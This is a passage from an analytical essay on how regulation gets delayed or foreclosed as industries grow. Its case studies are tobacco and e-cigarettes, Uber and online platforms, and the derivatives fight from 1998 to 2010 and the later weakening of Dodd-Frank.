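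A leading firm that accepts regulation in return for protection from competitors fits Stigler's theory of regulation. But the Act also required the FDA to reissue the 1996 rule that the Supreme Court had struck down, and it banned most flavours in cigarettes, though not menthol. The FDA proposed to ban menthol in cigarettes in 2022, but the new administration withdrew the plan in January 2025. The Act kept some of the old limits on the FDA, which may not ban cigarettes outright or require companies to remove all the nicotine.

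It is hard to say which change mattered most. According to the Surgeon General's report published by the CDC, the share of adults who smoked had fallen to about a quarter by the end of the 1990s. By 2009 it was about a fifth. In 2004 Congress had paid growers to give up their production quotas, which gave them less reason to defend the companies. The industry had split, and the 2008 election replaced a president who opposed the bill with one who had co-sponsored it. The lawsuits helped by discrediting the companies, but they came more than a decade before the Act.

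### How long the delay lasted and what it cost

The length of the delay depends on the rule.

| Rule | First official proposal or modern bill | In force | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of broadcast advertising | 1969 | 1971 | 2 years |
| Pack warning that names cancer | 1964 | 1985 | 21 years |
| FDA limits on marketing to minors | 1995 | 2010 | 15 years |
| FDA authority over cigarettes | 1963 | 2009 | 46 years |

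The broadcast ban was quick partly because the companies didn't fight it to the end. Since 1967, broadcasters had had to carry anti-smoking messages alongside cigarette commercials, and the ban removed most of those messages too. *Smoking, Public Policy, and Public Opinion* notes that the industry fiercely opposed some rules and accepted others. The two-year delay is therefore poor evidence of how fast Congress could overcome determined opposition.

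In the earlier calculation with a closing rate of 10 percent, waiting still had a fair amount of value when closures lasted 50 years on average. The 46-year wait for FDA authority is close to that case. But tobacco is only one industry, and the formula measures money rather than lives, which cannot be restored.

The harm to health from the delay is much less certain than the dates. Tobacco kills more than 400,000 people a year, but most of them would have smoked under any rule that Congress was likely to pass. The FDA's 1996 findings allow a rough calculation for its own rule. The agency estimated that one in three young people who become regular smokers will die early as a result. If the rule would have kept 50,000 young people a year from becoming regular smokers, the 14 years between the final rule in 1996 and its return in 2010 added 700,000 smokers and about 230,000 early deaths, most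 of them decades later. If it would have stopped only 10,000 a year, the delay added about 47,000 early deaths.

Both starting figures are assumptions, and even the lower one could be too high. A 1992 law had already pressed states to ban sales to minors, and the 1998 settlement limited some of the same marketing. Higher cigarette prices after the settlement also discouraged teenagers from smoking. However, the calculation covers only one rule and leaves out any benefit stronger warnings might have had after 1964.

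### E-cigarettes as a second test

E-cigarettes, which heat a liquid containing nicotine, reached the American market around 2007. The industry was young then, so it is a fairer test of whether governments lose the option to regulate as firms grow.

The FDA acted early on e-cigarettes but used the wrong law. In 2009 it blocked a shipment from the company Sottera, arguing that e-cigarettes were unapproved drug devices. A federal appeals court rejected that theory in 2010 because Sottera had made no medical claims. The court followed the Brown & Williamson decision, so Congress's past handling of cigarettes affected a product that hadn't existed at the time.

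This time, however, the FDA had another law to use, and in 2011 it announced that it would regulate e-cigarettes under the 2009 Act. It first needed a rule declaring them to be tobacco products, which it proposed in April 2014 and finalized in May 2016. Meanwhile, the share of high school students who had used an e-cigarette in the past month rose from 1.5 percent in 2011 to 13.4 percent in 2014.

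Tobacco companies also bought into the e-cigarette industry. Lorillard bought the brand blu for $135 million in 2012, and by 2015 Altria, which owns Philip Morris USA, and Japan Tobacco had bought e-cigarette makers too. Wansley had thought tobacco companies might see e-cigarettes as a threat and join health groups in asking for strict rules. Once they owned e-cigarette makers, he expected their lobby, one of the most powerful in Washington, to resist such rules. Writing shortly before the final rule, he doubted that anything stricter than the 2014 proposal was still politically feasible.

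Through 2019, that forecast looked sound. Juul, a small device with high-nicotine pods, went on sale in 2015 and dominated the market within three years. In 2017 the FDA gave manufacturers until 2022 to apply for permission to keep existing products on sale. Altria paid $12.8 billion for 35 percent of Juul at the end of 2018, and by 2019 more than a quarter of high school students were using e-cigarettes.

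Regulation then became stricter than the 2014 proposal. Congress raised the national age for buying tobacco and e-cigarettes to 21 in December 2019, and several states banned flavours. In a suit brought by health groups, a federal judge forced the FDA to bring its deadline forward to 2020. The agency then rejected the great majority of applications, including those for most sweet flavours, and in April 2025 the Supreme Court unanimously overturned a lower court's decision against those rejections. When some makers switched to synthetic nicotine to escape the tobacco law, Congress extended the law to cover it in 2022. By 2024 about 8 percent of high school students were using e-cigarettes.

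Wansley's prediction was therefore wrong if it meant that strict rules would become impossible. The industry's growth had not permanently removed political support for such rules, and the surge in teenage use brought it back. But the FDA also had a large advantage that it had lacked with cigarettes, because Congress had passed the necessary statute in 2009, when e-cigarette companies were too small to have much influence on it. Most of the later restrictions needed only an agency decision, not a new majority in Congress, which supports the case for giving agencies broad authority early.

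Wansley was more accurate about enforcement. In September 2019 President Trump announced a plan to remove nearly all flavoured e-cigarettes from the market, but he adopted a narrower policy after protests from vapers and shop owners. That policy exempted disposable devices, and many teenagers switched to them. The FDA ordered Juul off the market in June 2022, but a court suspended the order almost immediately. The agency later withdrew the order, and in July 2025 it authorised Juul's tobacco and menthol products.

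Shops have continued to sell unauthorised disposable devices, mostly made in China, even though authorities seized millions in 2025. The large tobacco companies want the government to be tougher on those imports. Reynolds and Altria can afford the long scientific applications that the FDA requires, and strict enforcement would remove cheaper competitors that never applied.

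## Online platforms

Ride-hailing companies started out under taxi laws that mostly forbade what they were doing, while social media companies had a law protecting them. Both grew enormously within a few years and could reach their customers directly through an app. Ride-hailing companies used their apps to recruit riders to lobby for them. Social media companies have done this less often, but any politician who wants to restrict them has to consider how many voters use their services every day.

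### Growing first and changing the law later

*Regulatory Entrepreneurship* (Barry and Pollman, 2016) describes companies that enter a business knowing they will have to change the law to succeed. Uber is its main example. Most American cities required taxis to have a special licence and issued only a limited number. Uber launched in San Francisco in 2010, and within a few years it was matching passengers with ordinary drivers who used their own cars. It argued that it was a software company, so the taxi rules didn't apply.

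Uber's next step was to become too big to ban. It cut fares in San Francisco and Los Angeles by 25 percent and paid drivers the difference. The new customers could also lobby for the company. When Virginia ordered Uber to stop operating, it sent its users the contact details of the official responsible, and hundreds of them emailed him. Uber also hired lobbyists, and within 48 hours the state's transportation secretary had told the department not to interfere with its drivers. In Illinois, Uber's petition against a bill drew 25,000 signatures in its first hour.

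Travis Kalanick, then Uber's chief executive, compared this to running for office, except that a product "can't win 51 to 49" and has to win 98 to 2. The campaign group Public Citizen's *Disrupting Democracy* quotes the remark.

In Callander's account, an industry gains political influence as a by-product of growth. Uber, however, pursued growth partly to gain influence, so how quickly cities lost the option to regulate it depended in part on how much money its investors were willing to lose on each ride. A city that took the usual time to study a new service gave Uber enough time to gain that influence.

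Uber's victory didn't necessarily harm the public. *Regulating Uber* (Thelen, 2018) reports that New York had increased its taxi licences only from about 12,000 to 13,000 in 75 years, and that one was worth about $1.3 million in 2014. Stigler expected industries to seek this kind of protection from competitors. *Lawbreaking as Lawmaking* (2024), a response to Barry and Pollman's argument, sees opportunities for democratic feedback in lawbreaking like Uber's.

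Barry and Pollman agree that popular support for a legal change is usually a good sign, except when harms fall on people outside the jurisdiction or a product's users are poorly informed. Uber also pushed for lower insurance requirements and weaker background checks than regulators wanted, and riders who signed a petition for cheap rides may have known nothing about either.

### Caps, fingerprints and state preemption

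In 2015, after Uber had added almost 12,000 cars to New York's streets in four years, Mayor Bill de Blasio proposed limiting its growth. Uber added a "de Blasio" option to its app, which showed a 25-minute wait and sent users to a petition. City Hall received more than 20,000 emails in five days and dropped the plan in July.

In August 2018 the City Council provided for minimum pay for drivers and froze most new licences for ride-hailing vehicles for a year, a limit the city later extended. Uber had far more riders by then than when the city lost its earlier attempt, which suggests that growth alone does not close the option to regulate. The harm had also become easier to see. Traffic was heavy, many drivers earned little, and several drivers, including taxi owners in debt, had killed themselves. Groups representing drivers supported a limit because each new car competed with the existing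 ones, so Uber's growth had created support for regulation within its own workforce.

During the delay, the number of for-hire vehicles rose from about 63,000 in 2015 to more than 100,000, and the freeze let existing vehicles keep working. New York could still stop further growth, but returning to the 2015 level would have taken away thousands of drivers' livelihoods.

Uber and Lyft spent more than $8 million on a 2016 ballot measure in Austin, Texas, to replace local rules that required fingerprint checks for drivers. About 56 percent of voters rejected it, and both companies stopped operating in the city. The following year the Texas legislature took over regulation of ride-hailing, which cancelled the city's rules, and the companies came back. OnLabor's *Uber's Political Program in the States* lists Texas, Florida and Ohio as states that leave cities no control over these companies.

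In *Disrupting Regulation, Regulating Disruption* (2018), Collier, Dubal and Carter examined how American cities, state legislatures and courts dealt with Uber. Governments generally hadn't deregulated taxis before Uber arrived. The company ignored the existing rules, and governments then wrote separate rules for it, mostly on terms it found acceptable. Collier, Dubal and Carter call this "challenger capture". They describe a contest among elites in which riders and drivers had no independent power and depended on Uber or its opponents to speak for them. Thelen cites their finding that most state bills had more than 70 percent support from both parties.

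The Austin episode fits this account better than one in which politicians simply give in to riders, because the company lost among voters but won in the legislature. *Uber Über Regulation?* found that 31 of the 40 largest US cities approved ride-hailing companies, although existing interest groups limited acceptance somewhat. A city that approves a company can still add conditions later, so state preemption is a clearer loss of the option to regulate, as federal preemption was with cigarette warnings.

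### Proposition 22

California's biggest dispute was about employment. A 2019 state law, AB5, made it harder for companies to treat workers as independent contractors, who lack most employee protections. Uber, Lyft, DoorDash and other companies responded with Proposition 22, a ballot measure that exempted their drivers. They spent about $205 million on the campaign, roughly ten times as much as their opponents, and won about 59 percent of the vote in November 2020.

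Proposition 22 gave drivers some benefits, including guaranteed minimum earnings for the time they spend on trips. It also required a seven-eighths majority in the legislature for most amendments. A trial judge ruled it unconstitutional in 2021, but an appeals court reversed most of that decision in 2023, and the California Supreme Court unanimously upheld the measure in July 2024.

Nobody knows for sure how much of the vote came from the spending and how much from people who liked the service or feared higher fares. In Austin, money and popular apps hadn't been enough to win. Whatever the reason, California's legislature effectively lost the option to make these drivers employees by ordinary statute, and only another ballot measure could realistically restore it.

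Other rules remained possible. The 2023 decision had removed a provision that restricted future laws on collective bargaining, and in October 2025 Governor Gavin Newsom signed a law allowing ride-hailing drivers to unionise while remaining contractors. The law was part of a deal that also reduced the insurance the companies had to carry.

Seattle tried to give drivers bargaining rights on its own in 2015. In *U.S. Chamber of Commerce v. City of Seattle* (2018), the Ninth Circuit refused to exempt the ordinance from antitrust law because Washington State had not clearly authorised drivers to set fees together. A city can therefore lack the power to adopt a rule because its state has passed no law to support it.

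Gerstein and Gong (2022) report in *The Growing Role of Localities in the United States* that many states have passed laws excluding platform workers from employee protections. They also describe successes for workers. New York's highest court upheld unemployment benefits for a Postmates courier in 2020, and Massachusetts sued Uber and Lyft that year. The lawsuit ended in a 2024 settlement that guaranteed drivers $32.50 an hour for time spent on trips.

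### Why Uber did worse in Europe

Taxi companies fought Uber almost everywhere, but with different results. Thelen compared the United States, Germany and Sweden using interviews and 631 newspaper articles. In the United States, Uber dealt with cities one at a time and presented each dispute as a choice between innovation and a taxi monopoly.

German taxi companies had national associations, which took Uber to court within months. The legal risk kept drivers away, so passengers had to wait a long time for a car, and the service never became as popular as it was in American cities. In March 2015, less than a year after Uber launched its low-cost service in Germany, a court banned the service nationwide.

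The idea that governments must act before a company has many users fits Sweden less well. Sweden had deregulated taxis in 1990, so Uber entered easily and gained customers. The main dispute was about tax. Uber paid its drivers from the Netherlands, which left the Swedish authorities without the records they needed, and drivers typically set their meters to the minimum fare of 90 kronor however long the trip. Taxi companies, unions and tax officials argued that the welfare state depended on everyone paying their share. Uber ended its service with unlicensed drivers in 2016, and the government prepared rules that would let licensed drivers continue while making their income visible to the tax authorities.

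In a lecture reported by the South African research institute STIAS (2019), Thelen said that countries have to act quickly or mobilise consumer support. Germany acted quickly, while Sweden acted later by appealing to people as taxpayers.

European courts and lawmakers have also returned to the employment question. The UK Supreme Court ruled in 2021 that Uber drivers were workers entitled to the minimum wage. In 2024 the European Union adopted a directive that presumes employment where a platform controls the work, and gave member states until December 2026 to put it into national law.

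### How users become a source of power

Culpepper and Thelen (2019), in *Are We All Amazon Primed?*, developed a more general theory of what they call platform power. In their theory, politicians hesitate to regulate companies such as Google and Facebook because voters depend on their services and would resent any disruption. Political scientists usually explain business influence by lobbying or by the threat that firms will invest elsewhere, but Google and Facebook employ relatively few people, and nobody expects them to stop investing in their platforms because of a new rule. Platform power is close to Wansley's social-norm entrenchment, except that people depend on particular companies.

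Platform power should weaken when users' interests conflict with the company's, or when people think about an issue as citizens rather than consumers. In 2013, the American intelligence contractor Edward Snowden leaked documents showing that US agencies were collecting data from the big platforms. Public anger helped to considerably strengthen a privacy law that the European Parliament was working on. In 2018, many Americans turned against Facebook after learning that the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained Facebook users' data. California then passed a privacy law within a week of drafting it.

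Users can help a platform resist regulation only if they also vote in the place that makes the rule. Uber's riders mostly live in the city where they ride, while Airbnb's guests mostly live somewhere else. Culpepper and Thelen use this difference to explain why mayors have restricted Airbnb more than Uber, and why Airbnb took its case to the European Commission, which answers to a much wider population of travellers.

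The theory is hard to disprove, because its supporters can say people were thinking as consumers whenever a platform wins and as citizens whenever it loses. To test it, researchers would have to measure those attitudes before the outcome was known. Culpepper and Thelen do make one testable prediction: a platform that loses consumers' confidence should lose regulatory fights even if it keeps its market share. By October 2018, only 22 percent of people in one poll trusted Facebook a lot or a fair amount to protect their data. Facebook lost its regulatory fight in California, as predicted, but Congress passed no general privacy law in the years that followed.

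Popular platforms have also lost public fights. Facebook spent $45 million promoting a free, limited internet service in India, but the telecoms regulator ruled against it in 2016. When Australia planned a law to make platforms pay for news, Google used its own services to lobby Australians against it, as Good Authority's *Uber wants to limit its drivers' rights in California* notes. Facebook blocked news in Australia for several days in February 2021. Parliament passed the law that month, after the government made some concessions.

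TikTok is a more direct test of whether a platform's users can protect it from regulation. In March 2024 TikTok urged its American users to call Congress about a bill that would ban the app unless its Chinese owner, ByteDance, sold it. The calls overwhelmed congressional offices, but a House committee approved the bill 50 to 0 the same day. It became law in April, even though TikTok claimed 170 million American users. The Supreme Court upheld the law in January 2025, but President Trump repeatedly postponed enforcement until a deal for the American business closed in January 2026. TikTok's users didn't prevent the law, but their numbers probably made politicians reluctant to enforce it.

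### Section 230 and the missing American laws

In 1995 a New York court ruled that the online service Prodigy could be liable for a user's post, partly because it moderated its message boards. Congress didn't want to discourage moderation, and in 1996 it passed Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which bars treating an online service as the publisher of what its users post. It also protects services that remove material in good faith. Facebook, launched in 2004, and YouTube, launched in 2005, grew under this protection.

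Section 230 has lasted despite powerful critics. Donald Trump and Joe Biden both called for its repeal in 2020, for different reasons. The main exception Congress made in the law's first 25 years was for sex trafficking, in 2018. But Section 230 benefits the industry, so its survival is weak evidence of whether a restriction adopted early would last.

The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act of 1998 is better evidence on that point. It requires a parent's consent before certain services collect data from children under 13. Congress passed it before today's social media companies existed, and they never got it repealed. The Federal Trade Commission strengthened its rules under the Act in 2013 and 2025. In the two-period example's terms, the early rule survived (a high q) while Congress was failing to pass new ones (a low s), and the case for acting early depends on that gap. However, a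 general-audience service could avoid much of the Act by not knowing its users' ages, so the companies had less reason to fight it than they would a stricter law.

The Commission asked Congress in 2000 for a general online privacy law, which Congress still hadn't passed by the end of 2025. A House committee approved a bill 53 to 2 in 2022, but it never reached the floor. Companies lobbied over its terms, but California's leaders also objected because the bill would have overridden their state's law. Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, shared their concern.

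Two years later the Senate voted 91 to 3 for a bill that included the Kids Online Safety Act, which would have required platforms to take reasonable care to protect minors from certain harms. The House didn't vote on the bill before the session ended, so broad support wasn't enough to pass it, as with the telephone tax. Technology companies opposed the Act, as did civil liberties groups that feared it would lead to censorship. Such lopsided votes make it unlikely that fear of angry users was the main obstacle.

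States have filled some of the gap. About 20 had general privacy laws by 2025, but federal judges blocked several state laws on children's use of social media, mostly on free-speech grounds. Plaintiffs have also gotten around part of Section 230 by suing over a product's design rather than users' posts. In one such case, a Los Angeles jury found in March 2026 that YouTube and Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, had been negligent.

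### Late rules in Europe and Australia

The European Union adopted two major laws on platforms in 2022, eighteen years after Facebook's launch. The Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create, and to give researchers access to data. The Digital Markets Act restricts how a few dominant companies treat competitors and combine personal data. Fines can reach 6 percent of worldwide turnover under the Digital Services Act and 10 percent under the Digital Markets Act, or more for repeated violations.

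So far the fines have been much smaller. In April 2025 the European Commission fined Apple €500 million and Meta €200 million under the Digital Markets Act. Meta's fine was less than 0.2 percent of its 2024 revenue. In December 2025 the Commission fined X, formerly Twitter, €120 million, its first fine under the Digital Services Act. Later that month the US government barred Thierry Breton, a former European commissioner who had championed the Act, from entering the country. With no giant social media company of its own, Europe had no difficulty passing these laws, but enforcing them brings it into conflict with the US government, because several of these companies are American.

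Australia went further on children. In November 2024 its parliament set a minimum age of 16 for accounts on major social media platforms, with fines of up to A$49.5 million for companies that don't take reasonable steps to comply. The rule took effect on 10 December 2025. In January 2026 the government said platforms had removed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts. That figure doesn't measure how many children were affected or how many opened new accounts.

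Other governments soon followed. France's National Assembly voted in January 2026 for a minimum age of 15. In February, Spain's prime minister announced plans for a minimum of 16, and in March, Indonesia announced a similar limit for high-risk platforms.

Culpepper and Thelen's theory helps explain why this kind of rule could pass so late. The users who lose their accounts are too young to vote, and their parents, who can vote, keep theirs. The European laws also leave the services running. If an industry's strength comes from adult users, a late rule has a better chance of passing when it takes little away from them.

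### Does a home industry explain who acted?

Australia and most of the European Union could regulate social media without threatening a large domestic industry. The TikTok law fits the same pattern. Congress quickly passed a far harsher measure against a Chinese-owned service than it had ever passed against an American one, though its main concern was national security.

California doesn't fit this pattern, because Google and Meta are based there, yet it passed the country's first general state privacy law and has repeatedly tried to regulate services for children. China also restricted its own large technology companies in 2021, when it fined the online retailer Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan and limited minors to about three hours of online gaming a week. However, China's leaders don't depend on competitive elections, and Culpepper and Thelen expect their theory to apply only in democracies.

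Ride-hailing gives the home-industry explanation even less support. Uber was a foreign company in both Germany and Sweden, but Germany shut down Uber's low-cost service while Sweden adapted its rules. Most large American cities, like Stockholm, did not host Uber's headquarters, but they still let it operate.

A simple comparison of the United States with Europe can't separate the effect of having a home industry from the effect of the many ways to block a bill in Congress. California has the industry without Congress's obstacles, and it has legislated much more. This suggests federal procedure and disputes over preemption account for a good part of Congress's failure to legislate.

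Most of the rules in these cases were delayed rather than lost for good. New York got its cap after three years, and California's drivers got a route to bargaining rights. The losses that look most durable are city control of ride-hailing in states such as Texas and the California legislature's ability to make drivers employees by ordinary statute. In both cases the companies used their strength to obtain a new law that took the decision away from those who had been making it. A government that wants to keep its options open therefore has to watch for preemption bills and ballot measures as well as user growth.

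## Finance

A derivative is a contract whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate or a share price. Two parties negotiate an over-the-counter derivative privately instead of trading it on an exchange. For example, a company with a variable-rate loan can agree to pay a bank a fixed rate and receive a variable one, which protects the company if interest rates rise.

In the early 1990s the US government chose to regulate the swaps market lightly while keeping the power to do more later. Congress allowed the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which oversees futures markets, to exempt swaps from the rule that futures must trade on an exchange. The agency did so in 1993 but kept its prohibitions on fraud and manipulation, and limited the exemption to customised contracts between financially sophisticated parties. In 1994 the Treasury secretary and the heads of the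 main market regulators assured Congress in a letter that the CFTC's authority to add conditions "can always be drawn upon". Born (1998) reminded Congress of the letter in *Testimony of Brooksley Born*, when her agency was about to lose that authority.

### The dispute of 1998

Brooksley Born chaired the CFTC from 1996 to 1999. On 7 May 1998 the agency published a request for comment, known as a concept release, on whether the exemptions still suited a market that had grown and changed so much, and whether dealers needed rules on capital, record-keeping, reporting and sales practices. The agency did not propose any rules in the release, and Born promised that any new obligations would apply only to future contracts. She already had some evidence of harm. Congress's audit office had counted 360 losses by users of derivatives, 58 percent of which reportedly involved concerns about how dealers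 had sold the contracts. Orange County, California, had gone bankrupt after derivatives losses, and by the time Born testified to Congress that July, Merrill Lynch had agreed to pay the county $400 million to settle claims over the sales.

Other officials had tried to stop Born before she published anything. Project On Government Oversight's *How the Clinton Team Thwarted Effort to Regulate Derivatives* describes an unknown author's handwritten notes of a meeting that April. According to the notes, Treasury Secretary Robert Rubin said the financial community was "petrified" and the Treasury would publicly deny the CFTC's jurisdiction if Born went ahead. The notes also say that Alan Greenspan, who chaired the Federal Reserve, worried that the business would move to London and that regulators would be unable to put the cork back in the bottle. His second worry is the standard option-value argument,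 with regulation as the step that is hard to reverse.

Banks and brokers were just as hostile. Rubin's deputy, Lawrence Summers, reportedly called Born to say he had 13 bankers in his office who predicted the worst financial crisis since the Second World War, according to Public Citizen's *Unregulated Derivatives Trading*. In its comment letter, the Securities Industry Association (1998) argued that the CFTC had no power to decide whether swaps fell under its statute, because Congress had reserved that decision for itself.

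The Treasury, the Federal Reserve and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) then drafted legislation to stop the CFTC from making rules while a group of regulators studied the market. Under the House version, the CFTC would have needed the Treasury secretary's approval even to propose a rule on swaps. Born objected that the CFTC would be unable to respond to a crisis, while other agencies could continue with their own derivatives rules.

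Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund that had used derivatives to make enormous bets with borrowed money, nearly collapsed that September, and the Federal Reserve arranged a $3.6 billion private rescue. In October, Congress nevertheless barred the CFTC from acting for six months. Born left in June 1999, and in November the remaining regulators recommended excluding many financial derivatives from the CFTC's oversight.

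Congress followed that advice in December 2000 by attaching the Commodity Futures Modernization Act to a large spending bill. *The Commodity Futures Modernization Act of 2000* (Jickling, 2003) describes the Act as the most significant change to the underlying statute in 25 years. The Act put most swaps between large or wealthy parties beyond the CFTC's reach and barred states from using their gambling laws against those swaps. Regulators thus lost a power that they had called permanently available six years earlier.

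### How large the market was

The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), an institution owned by central banks, measures this market in two ways. The notional amount is the total on which parties calculate their payments, which is far more than they could lose. Gross market value is the cost of replacing every contract at current prices, before parties offset what they owe each other.

| Date | Stage | Notional amount, $ trillion | Gross market value, $ trillion |
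|---|---|---|---|
| June 1998 | A month after the concept release | 70 | 2.4 |
| December 2000 | The Act passes | 95 | 3.2 |
| June 2008 | Peak before the crisis | 673 | 35 (highest in 2008) |
| June 2018 | After ten years of reform | 595 | 10 |
| June 2025 | Latest three-yearly survey | 846 | 21.8 |

The first row comes from BIS's *The global OTC derivatives market at end-June 1998* (1998). BIS's *Central Bank Survey of Foreign Exchange and Derivatives Market Activity 1998* (1999) raised the notional figure to $72 trillion. Adjusted for exchange rates and a change in reporting, the market had grown about 130 percent since March 1995. The total for 2000 follows from BIS's *The global OTC derivatives market at end-June 2001*, and the market value from BIS's *Slowdown of the global OTC derivatives market* (2001).

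The market grew by about a third between the concept release and the Act, then sevenfold in the next seven and a half years. Most of this growth came after Congress had closed the option to regulate, so it can't explain why Congress did so. But the market was already very large in 1998, and a few firms dominated it. The BIS collected its figures from 75 institutions that accounted for nearly 90 percent of activity, the kind of group that Olson expected to organise easily.

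### Did the industry block officials or agree with them?

If Rubin and Greenspan wanted to regulate derivatives but could not overcome the banks, the episode is a clear example of interest-group entrenchment. If they thought regulation was a bad idea, the government still had the option, at least until the 2000 Act, and decided not to use it.

Rubin later gave the first explanation, saying that he had favoured regulating derivatives but that all the forces in the system were against it and there was no prospect of mobilising public opinion. Crooked Timber's *Brooksley Born and Alan Greenspan* (2008) argues that this is hard to believe, since Rubin had joined Greenspan in asking Congress to stop Born. Rubin also had an obvious reason to say it after the crash. But the notes from April 1998 give him some support, because they record him saying that he disagreed with how the CFTC was proceeding,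 not with the substance of its actions.

Greenspan plainly believed what he was saying. In *The regulation of OTC derivatives* (Greenspan, 1998), he told Congress that the CFTC's statute was designed to stop traders from cornering grain harvests, which are limited, while nobody can corner the supply of dollars or government bonds. He argued that professional traders could check each other's finances and that dealers would lose business if they lost their reputations. He expected derivatives losses to "mushroom" in the next downturn but saw no reason to doubt the market's underlying stability. On the day of the concept release, he had conceded that nobody would know how vulnerable the structure was until a crisis tested it. In an option-value model, that uncertainty is a reason to keep the CFTC's authority intact, whether or not the agency uses it yet.

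Many others shared his view. Brookings' *It's Time for Sensible Regulation of Derivatives* describes general, though not universal, agreement in Washington that financial deregulation would help the economy. In October 2000 the House passed an earlier version of the Act by 377 votes to 4. Gensler (2010), who had worked under Rubin and later ran the CFTC, knew of no major country that had directly regulated these markets in nearly 30 years. Banks had influence in other countries too, but it seems more likely that regulators around the world made the same mistake than that lobbyists defeated all of them.

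Rivalry between agencies also played a part. The SEC had proposed its own rules for large derivatives dealers in December 1997, so it did not oppose all regulation of the market. Born told Congress that the Treasury, the Federal Reserve and the SEC wanted to divide her agency's jurisdiction among themselves. In 1999 a White House economist suggested that the report on Long-Term Capital Management should blame financial innovation for outdated rules, partly because this "absolves us of regulating badly in the past".

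The size of the market could have deterred officials without any lobbying. Under the CFTC's statute, a swap that counted as a future and did not qualify for an exemption was illegal. Rubin warned that even asking whether swaps were futures could create uncertainty over trillions of dollars of contracts. His concern was reasonable, but probably exaggerated. Born's staff looked for signs that the concept release had disrupted the market and found none. Sarah Rosen, a White House adviser, pointed out that by the Treasury's reasoning the government could never discuss regulating any market. She wrote that without a better justification, it "sounds like Treasury wants to protect the traders from regulation".

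Born told the television programme *Frontline* that some of her opponents were purists about free markets and others wanted to keep the big banks happy. This mix of motives fits the record best. Belief in free markets seems enough to explain Greenspan's position and much of the vote in Congress, while industry pressure probably mattered more at the Treasury. Born (2013) cites the official crisis inquiry's finding that the financial sector spent $2.7 billion on federal lobbying in the decade before the crisis. But this total covers every financial issue, and most of the decade came after the 1998 dispute.

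### Mortgage lobbying and votes in Congress

*A Fistful of Dollars* (Igan, Mishra and Tressel, 2011) combined lenders' lobbying disclosures with data on their loans. Between 2000 and 2007, the lenders that lobbied most intensively on mortgage lending and securitisation made larger loans relative to borrowers' incomes, expanded their lending faster, and packaged and sold a faster-growing share of their loans to investors. By 2008, more borrowers were behind on their payments in the areas where these lenders had grown fastest.

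These lenders' shares did unusually badly during the rescue of the investment bank Bear Stearns and the collapse of Lehman Brothers, and unusually well when the government announced its bailout. The lenders were also more likely to receive bailout money.

Aggressive companies may both lobby more and lend more recklessly. To check this, an earlier version of the study, Igan, Tressel and Mishra (2009), looked at lobbying on issues unrelated to mortgages and concluded that its results held up. It also used differences in state lending laws. These checks make it less likely that lobbying is just a sign of an aggressive company, but they don't rule out reverse causation, because lenders that depended on risky loans had more reason to lobby. The study also didn't test whether Congress would have passed stricter mortgage rules if these lenders had stayed out of politics.

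Mian, Sufi and Trebbi (2010), in *The Political Economy of the US Mortgage Default Crisis*, examined votes on two laws passed in 2008. Representatives were more likely to support help for homeowners if mortgage defaults had risen sharply in their districts, especially where elections were competitive. Those who had received more money from the financial industry were more likely to vote for the $700 billion bank rescue. The House rejected the rescue by 228 to 205, then passed a revised version four days later. Conservative members responded less to both constituents and donors. Wright similarly found that general views on business mattered more than tobacco money. But the rescue vote concerned public money for banks, so it is weak evidence on whether donations prevent regulation.

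*The Political Economy of the Subprime Mortgage Credit Expansion* (Mian, Sufi and Trebbi, 2013) examines congressional voting on housing from 2002 to 2007. During those years, the mortgage industry increasingly directed its campaign contributions to representatives from districts with many subprime borrowers, people with poor credit histories who paid higher rates. Both the contributions and the share of subprime borrowers in a district became better predictors of how representatives voted on housing bills. The rest of the financial industry showed no such pattern.

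Lenders and their customers therefore both appear to have favored looser credit. A representative who resisted it risked disappointing voters who hoped to buy a home as well as donors who hoped to lend to them. This looks more like the politics of ride-hailing than the derivatives dispute, in which few voters knew what was at stake.

### What the crisis reopened

When house prices fell, the insurer AIG had $79 billion of exposure to mortgage-related products through derivatives, and taxpayers had to rescue it. The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Derivatives and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission* explains that firms had built up large derivatives positions that nobody was monitoring. Without a reporting trail, no one knew during the panic which firms stood to lose if another failed.

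Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act in July 2010, less than two years after Lehman Brothers collapsed. The act put swaps under the CFTC and the SEC, in a system like the one for futures. Dealers must report swaps to databases and put many standardised ones through a clearing house, which stands between the two parties and collects collateral in case one fails. Finadium's *BIS says notional of OTC derivatives increases to $595 trillion* reports that by mid-2018 dealers cleared about 76 percent of interest-rate derivatives and 54 percent of credit default swaps, which are contracts that pay out if a borrower defaults.

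The speed of this reversal is some evidence that officials' beliefs had been a large part of the earlier obstacle. Banks were still rich and well organised in 2010, but Summers now called the old framework "manifestly inadequate" and Bill Clinton said he had been wrong to accept his advisers' view. Gensler said in the Los Angeles Times' *An about-face on derivatives* that they all should have pushed harder. But the bailouts had also made the banks unpopular, so the industry's influence changed at the same time as officials' beliefs. Even so, the final bill got only 60 votes in the Senate, the minimum needed to end debate.

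Congress had kept the option to regulate closed for less than ten years. In the earlier pollution calculation, a closure of that length weakened the case for waiting only slightly. But that calculation assumed gradual harm, and in finance Congress reopened the option only after a catastrophe.

It is uncertain how much of the damage Born's approach would have prevented. The official inquiry called the 2000 Act a "key turning point" on the way to the crisis, but Born was one of its members, and none of the four Republican appointees endorsed the report. Reckless mortgage lending would have caused heavy losses in any case. No one in 1998 could have designed rules around the derivatives that later ruined AIG. Credit derivatives were so new that the BIS did not identify them separately in its survey even at the end of 2000. The government did, however, give up having an agency with the authority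 to notice such a product and respond to it.

### How the new rules weakened

Congress began to relax Dodd-Frank within five years of passing it. One provision required banks to move some of their riskier swaps out of the subsidiaries that held federally insured deposits. In December 2014, Congress repealed most of that provision through a spending bill needed to keep the government open. The New York Times had reported the year before that Citigroup's recommendations appeared in more than 70 of the 85 lines of a House bill to make the same change.

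The larger retreat came in May 2018, when Congress raised the threshold at which banks automatically face stricter federal oversight, from $50 billion in assets to $250 billion. More than a dozen Senate Democrats voted for the change. Small and medium-sized banks have branches and borrowers in nearly every state, so they make better political allies than Wall Street. Silicon Valley Bank, whose chief executive had asked Congress in 2015 for a higher threshold, failed in March 2023 with about $209 billion in assets. The Federal Reserve's review blamed much of the failure on the bank's managers but also found that weaker rules and less assertive supervision had contributed.

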